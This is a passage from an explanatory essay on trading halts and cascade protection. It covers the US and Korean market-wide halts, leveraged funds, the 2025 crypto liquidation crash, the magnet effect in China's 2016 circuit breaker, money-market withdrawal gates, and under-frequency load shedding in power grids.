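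The group's report also contradicts itself on its main evidence. The group measured volatility by how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved each second. In the analysis, the volatility of most shares settled after the halts at about the level of other turbulent days that spring, and only exchange-traded products came close to the calm of January. But the conclusion puts volatility after the halts at "levels similar to the January 2020 levels". The analysis supports the weaker claim that trading after the halts was about as volatile as on nearby days without one.

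The group has better evidence that the halts did little harm. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, which suggests that the halts didn't scare buyers away, as some had feared. But the five busiest trading firms took a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so the restart depended heavily on a few firms' willingness to trade, and in 2015 such firms had often stayed away.

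### What happens after a single share pauses

Four market-wide halts are too few for a researcher to do much more than describe each one. Pauses in single shares are far more common, so they allow better studies.

Moise and Flaherty, two economists at the SEC, compared trading under price bands with trading under the simpler breakers that came before. After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier range, which suggests that many of the moves came from a temporary lack of buyers or sellers and had little to do with a company's value. Pauses became less common than under the old breakers for the larger, more heavily traded shares, but more common for the rest.

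The bands were also meant to reduce mistaken trades. Moise and Flaherty found no reduction compared with the earlier breakers, but their data did not show which cancelled trades were mistakes, so they counted all of them. They compared the periods before and after the bands took effect, so other changes in the market could have affected the result.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used a stronger design, comparing changes in Nasdaq order data around pauses with changes in similar cases without a pause. Pauses interrupted the immediate price trend and helped prices to reflect information, but afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) had also found higher volatility after discretionary halts.

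These results are compatible. If a pause brings in traders who disagree with the current price, the price has to move to reflect their views, and that movement raises measured volatility. So the Working Group's question, whether the market was calm afterwards, is not a very good test of whether a halt was useful. A better test is whether prices after the halt were closer to where they ended up days later, though this is harder to measure during a crisis because the right price keeps changing too.

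### Korea's year of halts

Korea's main share market, the KOSPI, had six market-wide halts between 2000, when the rule began, and the end of 2025. It had seven more by 13 July 2026, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026).

News reports give different counts of how many followed. In reports from the Yonhap news agency, The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) calls the halt on 29 July the eighth of the year, and its *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls the one on 6 November the tenth. The halt on 15 October, described in Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026), must be Yonhap's ninth. The earlier entries in the table come from The Korea Times for 26 June and 13 July, and from CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering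 circuit breakers* (2026) for 7 July.

| KOSPI halt in 2026 | Number in press counts | Reason given in the press |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 5 | Investors taking profits on technology shares |
| 7 July | 6 | Doubts about AI-related earnings |
| 13 July | 7 | Strikes by the United States and Iran |
| 28 July | Missing | Sell-off in big technology shares |
| 29 July | 8 | Doubts about spending on AI |
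| 15 October | 9 (inferred) | High US inflation |
| 6 November | 10 | Fears that the US election result would slow data-centre building |

Yonhap's numbering of the halts omits one on 28 July. Xinhua reported that halt at the time, and *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) describes market-wide halts on both 28 and 29 July. Yonhap therefore probably missed one, which would make the total eleven by 6 November. Korea's smaller market, Kosdaq, has its own breaker, and including its halts would raise the total further. On 15 October, Kosdaq and the main market halted 15 minutes apart.

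Sidecars, the five-minute suspensions of program trading, were far more frequent. The exchange had used them 43 times on the KOSPI by 30 July, or once every three or four trading days, compared with 26 times in all of 2008. The count includes suspensions for sharp rises as well as falls. The swings continued into late November. Sell sidecars took effect on two consecutive trading days, the second on Monday the 23rd, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The next morning the index jumped 5.6% and triggered a buy sidecar, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

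The halts did not stop the decline. When the 7 July halt began, the KOSPI was down 8%. It recovered to close 4.9% lower but lost another 5.4% on the next trading day, for a two-day loss of 10%. From the 6 July close to the 23 November close, the index lost 41%, with at least five market-wide halts during that period. The rule counted only losses since the previous day's close, so it did not prevent a long series of bad days.

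The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of the 12 halts before 13 July, but this is weak evidence that halts help. Twelve coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time, and markets without halts also often rebound after sharp falls. A better test would compare days when the index barely reached the 8% trigger with days when it narrowly missed, but there are too few of either for a confident answer.

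Lee reports that critics think the sidecar is too weak and may make things worse. Orders can pile up during the five-minute pause and arrive together afterwards, and investors may rush to trade as the market nears the threshold. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, argues instead that prices had risen too far and had to fall. If so, a mechanism that kept them up would have been harmful.

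### The leveraged funds

Many Korean analysts suspect that new leveraged funds, each tied to a single company's shares, made the falls worse. The funds began trading in Korea in late May and are tied to either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, two chipmakers so large that their shares drive the whole index.

A fund of this kind has to trade in the same direction as the market every day. Suppose it promises twice the daily return of a share and has 100 billion won of investors' money. It needs a position in the share worth 200 billion won, usually built with derivatives. If the share falls 8%, the position is worth 184 billion won and the investors' money shrinks to 84 billion. The fund now needs a position of twice that, or 168 billion, so it has to sell 16 billion won before the next day. If the share rises 8%, it has to buy the same amount. The larger such funds are relative to normal trading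 in the share, the more their trades add to the price move.

In the branching model of cascades, these funds raise λ, because each fall in price leads to more forced sales, and those sales to further falls. A 20-minute halt at noon does not lower λ, because the funds still have to sell, usually by the end of the day. A halt is more useful to investors who have borrowed to buy shares, if it gives them time to find cash. But Financial News reports that demands for cash added to the selling in July even after repeated halts.

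The timing fits this explanation, as five of the first seven halts of 2026 came after the leveraged funds appeared. But two came before, and the summer also brought doubts about AI profits and fighting in the Middle East. The most plausible account of the July falls seems to come from an analyst at Yuanta Securities Korea, who said that earnings and changes in investment banks' ratings started the decline, and that the leveraged funds, derivatives and foreign investors selling whole baskets of shares amplified it. If this is right, limiting the size of the funds would probably do more against the next crash than changing the length of the halt.

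### A crash with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on hundreds of venues, which have no common halt. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened higher tariffs on Chinese goods, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%. After the stock market closed for the weekend, Trump said the extra tariff would be 100%. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 that day, fell to around $105,000, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

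Crypto exchanges lend heavily and automatically close a customer's position when the collateral no longer covers the loan. Those sales lower the price, which uses up other customers' collateral. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, a record.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own prices, so it closed positions that would have stayed open at other exchanges' prices. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. A pause might have given traders time to notice the gap and buy the cheap tokens. But if only Binance had paused, its customers would have been unable to trade there while prices kept moving elsewhere, and some would have sold on other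 exchanges to limit their losses.

Stock investors, meanwhile, had an accidental halt of more than two days because the market was closed for the weekend. Trump softened the threat on Sunday, and on Monday the S&P 500 rose about 1.6%. Crypto prices partly recovered too, but by then the exchanges had closed many customers' positions. The comparison is limited evidence for halts, because stock investors borrow much less than crypto traders and worse news over the weekend would have lowered Monday's opening prices. Still, it suggests that a halt is more useful when a fall can force people out of the market before they learn whether the bad news will last.

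### Which falls a halt can stop

An example shows why the same rule can work on one day and fail on another. Suppose a share is worth $100, and there are standing orders to buy 1,000 shares at each whole dollar below that. A fund sells 10,000 shares at once. If the price reaches $92, lenders force other investors to sell another 10,000. Without any rule, the fund's order takes the price past $92 and triggers the forced sales, and the 20,000 shares push the price down to $80.

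Now suppose an exchange stops trading for five minutes when the price reaches $95, after the fund has sold 5,000 shares. If the pause attracts buyers for 1,000 shares a minute at $95, they can buy the remaining 5,000 when trading resumes, and the price never reaches $92. A price limit at $95 without a pause works just as well here, because the fund can sell to the new buyers as they arrive.

Both rules do much worse if the company has just lost a lawsuit and its shares are now worth only $85.

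| Rule | The share is still worth $100 | Bad news has cut its value to $85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to $80 | Falls at once to $85 or lower |
| Five-minute pause at $95 | Stops at $95 | Falls to $85 or lower five minutes later |
| Limit at $95, no pause | Stops at $95 | Trading dries up until the limit moves |

After bad news, the forced sales at $92 still happen unless borrowers raise money during the five-minute pause. The pause at least leads to an auction that can find the new price. If a price limit stays in place, sellers are stuck because nobody will pay $95 for something worth $85.

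The futures pause in May 2010 is close to the middle column of the table. So are many of the single-share moves that reversed after a pause, and mistaken orders that the firm cancels in time. The falls of March 2020 and most of Korea's falls in 2026 were mainly in the right-hand column, and forced selling added to them.

When the price reaches $95, however, an exchange cannot tell which of the two cases it faces, because both look like a sudden fall with few buyers. It has to apply the same rule to both and accept that some halts will only delay a fall. That is tolerable if the delay is short and the market reopens well, but a lot went wrong in August 2015 when the market reopened badly.

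## Does the prospect of a halt bring the crash closer?

Because traders know an exchange's halt rules in advance, anyone who has to sell that day has a reason to sell immediately when a halt looks likely. These early sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It has appeared most clearly where a halt would keep people from selling for hours or days. For pauses of a few minutes, the largest study found the opposite.

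### Why a trader might sell early

Subrahmanyam (1994) formalized the argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Traders in the model have to trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as needing cash. They normally spread their sales over time, because selling everything at once gets a worse price. But when there is a circuit breaker and the price is close to its trigger, they bring later sales forward. Each accepts a worse price to be sure of selling, and together they make prices swing more.

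A simple calculation shows how a few early sellers can prompt many others to sell. Let p be the chance of a halt, L the loss from being caught in it and c the cost of hurrying. Selling early pays when p × L is greater than c. Suppose ten funds want to sell, hurrying costs each of them 0.5% of the sale, and each early sale raises the chance of a halt by three percentage points. Being caught would cost the most vulnerable fund 10%, the next 9%, and so on down to 1%.

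If the chance of a halt starts at 4.5%, none of the ten funds sells early. If it starts at 5.5%, the most vulnerable fund sells, which raises the chance to 8.5%. That leads four more funds to sell, and their sales lead another four to do the same. Nine of the ten end up selling early, and the chance of a halt rises to 32.5%. But if the halt were so short that being caught in it cost each fund only a tenth as much, none of them would sell early at 5.5%.

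These early sales form a separate cascade that exists only because of the breaker. Without it, no fund would worry that the others' sales could trigger a halt and lock it in. So the breaker can couple traders more tightly before the halt that decouples them.

### A model with two investors

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) traces the magnet effect to borrowed money. The figures below come from a 2017 draft with the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang.

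The model covers one trading day and one share, which stands for the whole market. The share pays a single dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously and typically changes its expected size by about 3% over the day. If the price falls 5% below its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

Two kinds of investor trade the share. The optimist judges the dividend correctly and starts with 90% of the wealth. The pessimist underestimates it and, at the start of the day, values the share about 2% lower than the optimist does.

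Without a breaker, the price is an average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, so it stays close to the optimist's. The optimist still finds the share cheap and borrows to buy more. If all the shares together are worth $100, the model's formulas imply that the optimist borrows about $200 and holds about $290 of shares. The extra $190 comes from the pessimist, who sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less (short selling).

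While the market is open, the optimist can carry this debt without risking ruin by adjusting the holding after each piece of news. After the market closes, the optimist can no longer trade and would be wiped out by a fall of more than 31%. In the model, the share's value can fall by any amount while the market is closed, and neither investor will accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimist has to repay the whole debt by the time trading stops.

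Only the pessimist can buy the optimist's shares, and the pessimist has to buy back the shorted shares first and then put all remaining wealth into more shares. The price has to drop until the pessimist is willing to do that. At the moment of closure, the price equals the pessimist's valuation, even though the optimist still owns most of the wealth.

This is also why volatility rises near the trigger. Bad news there lowers the price in two ways: it reduces the expected dividend, and it moves the price from the optimist's valuation towards the pessimist's. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the trigger reaches 6%, compared with about 3% without a breaker, so news that cuts the expected dividend by 1% takes about 2% off the price. Three quarters of the way through, volatility at the trigger is 4.5%, because less of the day remains for the two investors to disagree about.

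The breaker also lowers the price less as the day goes on, by up to 1.2% early in the day but by at most 0.3% with a quarter of the day left. By the same arithmetic, a 15-minute pause in a US trading day should lower the price by less than 0.1%, unless a longer closure might follow.

With the breaker, the price moves across a range of more than 6.5% on fewer days, and across a range of 4.5% to 6.5% on more days. Some of the days that end at the limit are larger moves cut short, but others would never have reached the limit without the breaker. A regulator who sets the trigger by looking at years without a breaker will therefore underestimate how often it will stop trading.

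One of the draft's checks weakens these numbers. In a second version of the model, news arrives in 500 steps and the dividend can lose at most about half its value, so the optimist can keep some debt through a closure. The results hold when the optimist owns 30% or 60% of the wealth, but at 90%, the share used for all the figures above, they reverse, and the breaker raises prices and lowers volatility. The magnet effect in this model thus depends on how much of the wealth borrowers own and how bad they think the news could get while they cannot trade.

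Chen and colleagues find that a halt can still leave investors better off overall, depending on why they trade. Some trade to share risk, for example when a person whose job is at risk in a recession sells shares to someone more secure, and stopping those trades does harm. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, and a halt limits their losses. In the 2017 draft, this raised the pessimist's average share of wealth at the end of the day only from 9.57% to 9.64%. The draft also leaves out the benefits that the Brady task force had in mind, such as time to find cash, so it is better at showing a harm of halts than at weighing that harm against the benefits.

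### The test on futures data

Because real halts are rare, the researchers tested the model by looking at how trading changes as a halt gets closer. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, describes the test, which used individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came to the trigger.

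All of this fits the model, but large falls usually bring volatility and heavy trading even without a breaker, and a market close to its breaker has just had a large fall. The US rule offers a cleaner comparison, because the 7% and 13% triggers stop applying at 3:25 p.m. If the triggers attract prices, the effect should disappear at that minute. However, the market is rarely down nearly 7% at that time of day, so there are few cases to compare.

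Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the triggers in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The best-known case of a possible magnet effect is China's. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. In December the regulator announced a market-wide breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the index, up or down, would stop trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, report when the index reached each level.

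| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading between the two halts | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

On the Thursday, investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The rule had lasted four trading days, during which the stock market fell more than 10%.

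The regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Analysts told Fortune that the two triggers were too low and too close together. BOFIT notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so halts would have been frequent that summer even without a magnet effect.

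Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A ban on selling by shareholders with more than 5% of a company, which the regulator had imposed during the 2015 crash, was about to expire. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) mentions forecasts that more than a trillion yuan of shares could come onto the market. On the Thursday morning, the central bank also set a noticeably weaker exchange rate for the yuan. Jian and colleagues' claim that there were no major shocks in those four days therefore seems too strong.

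Shares kept falling after the rule ended, with the main Shanghai index losing 5.3% on 11 January and 6.4% on 26 January. This supports Deng's view that the breaker did not cause the slump. The breaker could still have sped up the last two percentage points of the fall on each halt day, which is what the magnet effect is meant to explain.

Jian and colleagues tested this with minute-by-minute data on index futures, comparing the four days with the breaker to the ten trading days before them. They counted price jumps, meaning moves too abrupt to be ordinary volatility. The CSI 300 futures had 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes without the breaker and 10 in 624 minutes with it, about three times the rate. Jumps became more likely as the index neared the 5% trigger. In a control period without a breaker, which also included a fall large enough to trigger one, distance from the 5% level made no significant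 difference. Demand for immediate trades rose near the trigger, while the supply of standing orders hardly changed.

This is better evidence than the American futures test because it includes a comparison with a fall when no breaker was in place, although it covers only ten jumps. It supports only part of the theory, since ordinary volatility stayed about the same near the trigger, whereas in the model of Chen and colleagues it rises steeply.

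Other researchers found the effect in shares as well as futures. *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found that both the Shanghai index and individual shares accelerated downwards towards their limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) also looked at a small group of shares that were rising to their own daily upper limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of those upper limits became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the breaker's trigger, which suggests that buyers were hurrying too.

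The most recent of these studies, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compares Chinese A-shares, which trade in yuan, with B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. It concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to information, and added to volatility and speculation. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Chinese Market Microstructure, Circuit Breakers and Herd Behaviour* (2020), compares the halt days with days that had similar news but no halt. It finds that falls on the halt days tended to lead to further falls, and that prices incorporated less information during the halts than in normal trading.

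These five works agree on the main point, but they all study the same two halt days, so they provide much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would.

The United States had a milder version of the same sequence on 27 October 1997. Chen and colleagues recount that trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and that by 3:30 the Dow had fallen another 200 points, enough to close the market early. A 2004 study by Goldstein and Kavajecz, cited by Jian and colleagues, examined traders' behaviour in New York that month and found evidence consistent with a magnet effect.

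### Halts that did not attract prices

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham 2018) found evidence to the contrary in by far the largest sample, 3,271 volatility interruptions in single shares on two major European exchanges. As prices neared the trigger, trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all eased, whereas a rush to get out would have made trading faster and more aggressive. Falling prices even turned back up slightly before the interruption. These results held with more or less high-frequency trading, and whether or not the exchange disclosed its triggers.

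Every case in this sample ended in a trading pause. Because the sample leaves out price falls that stopped before triggering one, acceleration should have been easier to find. It still didn't appear, which is good evidence that short pauses in single shares don't cause a rush to trade, but we can infer little from this about closing a whole market for the day.

The exchanges' evidence is less useful here. Their industry group, the World Federation of Exchanges, announced a study of the four US halts of March 2020, using detailed trade and quote records, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (Markets Media, 2022) gives the study's main result, that returns stabilised on average. That can be true even if traders rushed to sell before the halts. March 2020 is also a poor test of the magnet effect,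 because three of the four halts came too soon after the opening to leave much time for a rush.

The evidence on daily price limits for single Chinese shares is harder to reconcile with the theory. A share that falls to its lower limit may have no buyers until the next day, so its owners have good reason to sell early. Yet *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that price movements slowed as shares approached either limit, especially the lower one. The study partly attributes this to institutions and professional individual investors. These investors may buy near the lower limit because they think the fall has gone too far, and there may be enough of them to slow it in ordinary times, though there evidently weren't on 7 January 2016.

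### Withdrawal gates in money-market funds

Money-market funds hold short-term debt, and investors use them much like bank accounts, expecting to be able to withdraw on any day. Prime funds lend to banks and companies, and this debt can be hard to sell in a crisis. A fund repays those who withdraw first by selling whatever is easy to sell.

The SEC tried to stop such runs with rules it adopted in 2014, which took effect in 2016. The BIS's *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* explains that a prime fund could suspend withdrawals (a "gate") or charge a fee for them once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. Weekly liquid assets are cash, government debt and anything else the fund can turn into cash within a week. A gate could last up to ten working days, which is a serious problem for a company that keeps its payroll in the fund.

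Withdrawals bring the trigger closer even if nobody panics, because a fund normally pays them out of its liquid assets. If a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is liquid, and investors withdraw $14.3 million, it is left with $25.7 million of liquid assets out of $85.7 million, or 30%. Every large investor could do this calculation, because funds had to publish their percentage of liquid assets daily.

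In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of the funds' assets, according to VoxEU's *Prime money funds during COVID-19*. Institutional investors were more likely to leave funds closer to the 30% line, both in the United States and offshore. No fund imposed a gate, but BlackRock told clients that month that fear of a gate or fee had effectively turned the line into a trigger for withdrawals.

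Institutions watched most closely how much a fund could turn into cash within a week, the figure to which the rule had attached the gate. Investors worried about getting money out at once should have looked first at the daily figure. This suggests that they were responding to the rule and not simply leaving the funds shortest of cash, which would have been sensible without any rule. The fund industry's association, ICI, likewise argued in *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around* that the 30% level mattered only because regulators had drawn a line there, and that funds near it could still have met withdrawals. ICI had an interest in blaming the rule, but the pattern of withdrawals supports its argument on this point.

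The threshold also weakened the buffer it was meant to protect, because it gave fund managers a reason to keep their liquid assets and sell other debt into a falling market.

In July 2023 the SEC removed the link between liquid assets and fees, along with the funds' power to impose temporary gates. Instead, prime funds for institutions generally have to charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund. This rule still has a threshold, but investors can't watch a fund approach it during the day, and those who leave in a rush have to cover the costs they impose on the fund.

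### When to expect a rush

People sell early when p × L is greater than c, and this condition explains most of the difference between these cases. A visible threshold lets people judge p, the chance of a halt. The loss from being caught in a halt, L, is higher if the halt is long or its length is uncertain, or if being stuck carries a penalty, such as when a debt falls due. The cost of selling early, c, stays low if people have a cheap way out before the halt.

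| Case | Visible threshold | Length of halt | Penalty for being caught | Way out beforehand | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 7% closure, 2016 | Yes | Rest of the day | High for borrowers | Yes, at falling prices | Probably |
| US prime funds, 2020 | Yes | Up to ten working days | High for firms with bills to pay | Yes, at almost full value | Yes |
| European interruptions | Sometimes | A few minutes | Usually low | Yes | No |
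| Chinese limits on single shares | Yes | Often until the next day | Moderate | Yes | Mixed evidence |
| US halts, March 2020 | Yes | 15 minutes | Usually low | Little time on three of four days | Unclear |

A visible threshold is not enough on its own to cause a rush, since the European interruptions caused none even where traders knew the trigger. The length of the halt and the penalty seem to matter more, but China and the prime funds had all four conditions, so these cases cannot show how much each one contributes. The funds are the clearest case, probably because leaving them cost investors almost nothing, whereas selling shares in a hurry means taking a worse price. Even a small chance of a gate was therefore reason enough to leave.

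Some proposals would change what triggers the halt. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should monitor direct signs of disorderly trading as well as prices. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level. But traders can also watch volatility and might learn to anticipate that trigger.

A simpler remedy is to require a much larger fall for the long closure than for the short pause. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market until the next day. After a 7% halt in the United States, the index has to fall another six points to trigger a second 15-minute pause and another 13 points to close the market for the day.

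## How do power grids disconnect parts of themselves to save the rest?

Power grids have no magnet effect, because generators, unlike traders, don't rush to act when a disconnection looks likely. But grids have far less time to respond than a stock exchange does. An area that loses a tenth of its supply may have two seconds before it must start cutting off customers.

### How trouble spreads through a grid

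The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. Alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in most of the world and at 60 Hz in North America. Conventional generators are heavy rotating machines, and those on the same grid turn in step at a speed tied to the frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Low frequency can damage turbines, so generators in continental Europe may disconnect below 47.5 Hz, and each one that does makes the shortage worse.

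A cascade can also begin when supply is plentiful. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, in proportions determined by physics, not the operator. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree, it short-circuits and disconnects too. Imai (2007), an engineer at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), notes that in the early stages of major blackouts, lines and transformers disconnected too quickly for operators to intervene by hand.

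Voltage can also collapse. It drops along a heavily loaded line, and some equipment, such as air conditioners, then draws more current to do the same work, which lowers the voltage further. Egawa (2009) attributes a large blackout around Tokyo in July 1987 to a voltage collapse that followed an unusually fast rise in demand at the end of the lunch break. Frequency can stay close to normal during such a collapse, so relays that measure only frequency may not detect it.

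Finally, generators can fall out of step. The power P flowing between two groups of generators depends on the angle δ by which one group's rotation leads the other's. In simplified form, P = M sin δ, where M is the maximum power that the lines between them can transfer. Suppose two identical lines carry half their joint maximum, so δ is 30°. If one line fails, M halves, and the other can carry the same power only at 90°, the peak of the sine curve. The sending generators speed up as the angle widens, and they overshoot 90°. Beyond 90°, less power gets through as the angle widens, so they speed up even more and lose synchrony. Kowada, Nishino and colleagues show in *Recent Wide Area Special Protection Scheme without Telecommunication* how one group of generators after another can fall out of step this way, until a large area loses power.

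### Four layers of protection

Grids have four main layers of automatic protection, which act roughly in this order.

| Layer | Trigger | What it disconnects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | A fault on one line or machine | That line or machine | Standard everywhere |
| Special protection schemes | A fault that engineers studied in advance | Selected generators or customers | In service |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a set level | Blocks of customers | In service, and compulsory in the EU |
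| Controlled islanding | Signs that the grid is about to break up | All lines along a boundary | In service for particular areas; methods that choose a boundary during the emergency are mostly at the simulation stage |

A relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker if they indicate a fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. According to the *Review of 1998 Disturbances* by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, human operators manage the steady state and automatic protection makes the "necessary millisecond decisions". TEPCO's *Improvement in Protection Relay Performance* says that a relay that fails to operate can start a cascade. A relay that works correctly can also spread a disturbance, because disconnecting its line shifts that line's load to neighbouring lines.

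Special protection schemes are for faults that relays alone would not contain. TEPCO's *Development of Special Protection System* explains that engineers study severe faults on the future grid and consider a scheme wherever they expect a cascade. For example, a line fault near the many power stations along Tokyo Bay in Chiba could throw many of them out of step. A scheme in service there since 2007 monitors the lines and power flows and calculates in advance how much demand to disconnect for a fault of a given size, according to the National Museum of Nature and Science's *Preventing major power disruptions* (2021).

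Other schemes disconnect generators. If a fault stops a power station from exporting its full output, disconnecting one generator leaves less surplus power to speed up the rest. Matsuzawa, Yanagihashi and colleagues (1995), in *Stabilizing control, system preventing loss of synchronism from extension*, report that a TEPCO system disconnected the minimum number of generators during a severe fault on 22 May 1992, and the others stayed in step.

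Many such schemes rely on a central computer that is notified of the fault and sends out commands. Kowada and colleagues describe newer Japanese systems that do all their calculations on site, so they don't depend on a communication link. How well either kind works depends on the studies behind it, and those studies may not cover Perrow's "normal" accidents, which combine failures that nobody thought to list. Under-frequency load shedding doesn't need a list of possible failures, because a power shortage lowers the frequency whatever caused it.

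### Two seconds to 49 Hz

Suppose an area uses 10,000 MW and imports 1,000 MW of it over a line that suddenly fails. Its generators have an inertia constant of 5 seconds on a 10,000 MW base, which means that their rotation stores enough energy to supply 10,000 MW for 5 seconds. That is 50,000 megawatt-seconds, and the shortage drains 1,000 of them, or 2%, every second. The energy of a rotating machine depends on the square of its speed, so a 2% loss of energy is about a 1% loss of speed. The frequency therefore starts to fall by 1% of 50 Hz, or 0.5 Hz, per second. Engineers write this as

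df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS) = −(50 × 1,000) / (2 × 5 × 10,000) = −0.5 Hz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortage, H the inertia constant and S the base. At this rate the frequency reaches 49 Hz in two seconds and 47.5 Hz in five.

Power stations keep some output in reserve and release it automatically, but in continental Europe the full reserve can take up to 30 seconds to arrive. Demand also falls slightly, because many motors slow down as the frequency drops. *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, assumes that demand falls by 2% per hertz. In this example, that delays the drop to 49 Hz by only about a quarter of a second.

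One of the shedding plans ENTSO-E recommends has ten steps. Each step disconnects 5% of demand, the first at 49 Hz and the others at intervals of 0.1 Hz below that. ENTSO-E advises that the breaker should open within 150 milliseconds of the relay detecting the threshold. The table applies this plan to the example, leaving out the reserves and the fall in demand.

| Seconds since the line failed | Frequency | Event | Remaining shortage |
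|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 Hz | The import line fails | 1,000 MW |
| 2.00 | 49.00 Hz | Relays detect the first threshold | 1,000 MW |
| 2.15 | 48.93 Hz | The first 500 MW of demand disconnects | 500 MW |
| 2.25 | 48.90 Hz | Relays detect the second threshold | 500 MW |
| 2.40 | 48.86 Hz | Another 500 MW disconnects | None |

The frequency stops falling at 48.86 Hz. A tenth of the demand has lost power, the rest still has it, and the reserves can raise the frequency back towards 50 Hz. An operator would have had two seconds to notice the alarm, work out the size of the shortage, choose which districts to cut off and open the breakers.

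The relays don't have to measure the shortage, because a larger shortage makes the frequency fall past more thresholds. If the area lost 3,000 MW with the same inertia, six blocks would disconnect, and the frequency would stop falling at about 48.46 Hz after 1.3 seconds.

Small delays can cause unnecessary disconnections, however. If each step took 350 milliseconds, the frequency in the 1,000 MW example would fall below 48.8 Hz before the second block had disconnected. A third block would follow, cutting off 500 MW of demand. ENTSO-E sets an upper limit of 300 milliseconds for each step. With half the inertia, even 150 milliseconds would leave no margin before the third step.

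Inertia is falling in many grids because wind farms and solar panels connect through electronics, which don't normally add any. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) therefore examines how fast the frequency would change if the continental grid broke in two at various places.

### How much demand to disconnect

ENTSO-E simulated 15 new shedding plans, along with the existing national settings, against losses of 1% to 60% of supply. The best plans had eight to ten equal steps and could disconnect 40% or 50% of demand in total. Plans that stopped at 20% could not restore the frequency after large losses. One plan with a small first step and larger later ones coped with big shortages but never gave an acceptable result for shortages below 10% of demand, which are much more likely.

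Steps that are too large cause the opposite problem. At peak demand, a plan with steps of 12.5% always cut off too much, and the frequency ended up too high. Some generators disconnect at high frequency, so excessive shedding can cause a new loss of supply. Together, the existing settings disconnected about 13% of demand at 49 Hz. In the example, they would cut off 1,330 MW to cover a shortage of 1,000 MW.

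*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) made similar limits binding. Continental countries must disconnect 5% of demand at 49 Hz and about 45% by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Ireland's much smaller grid must be able to disconnect about 60% by 48.5 Hz.

Rooftop solar panels complicate this, because cutting off a district also cuts off its panels. On a sunny day, that may save little power or even deepen the shortage. ENTSO-E expects operators to need more relays, closer to customers, to disconnect demand more selectively.

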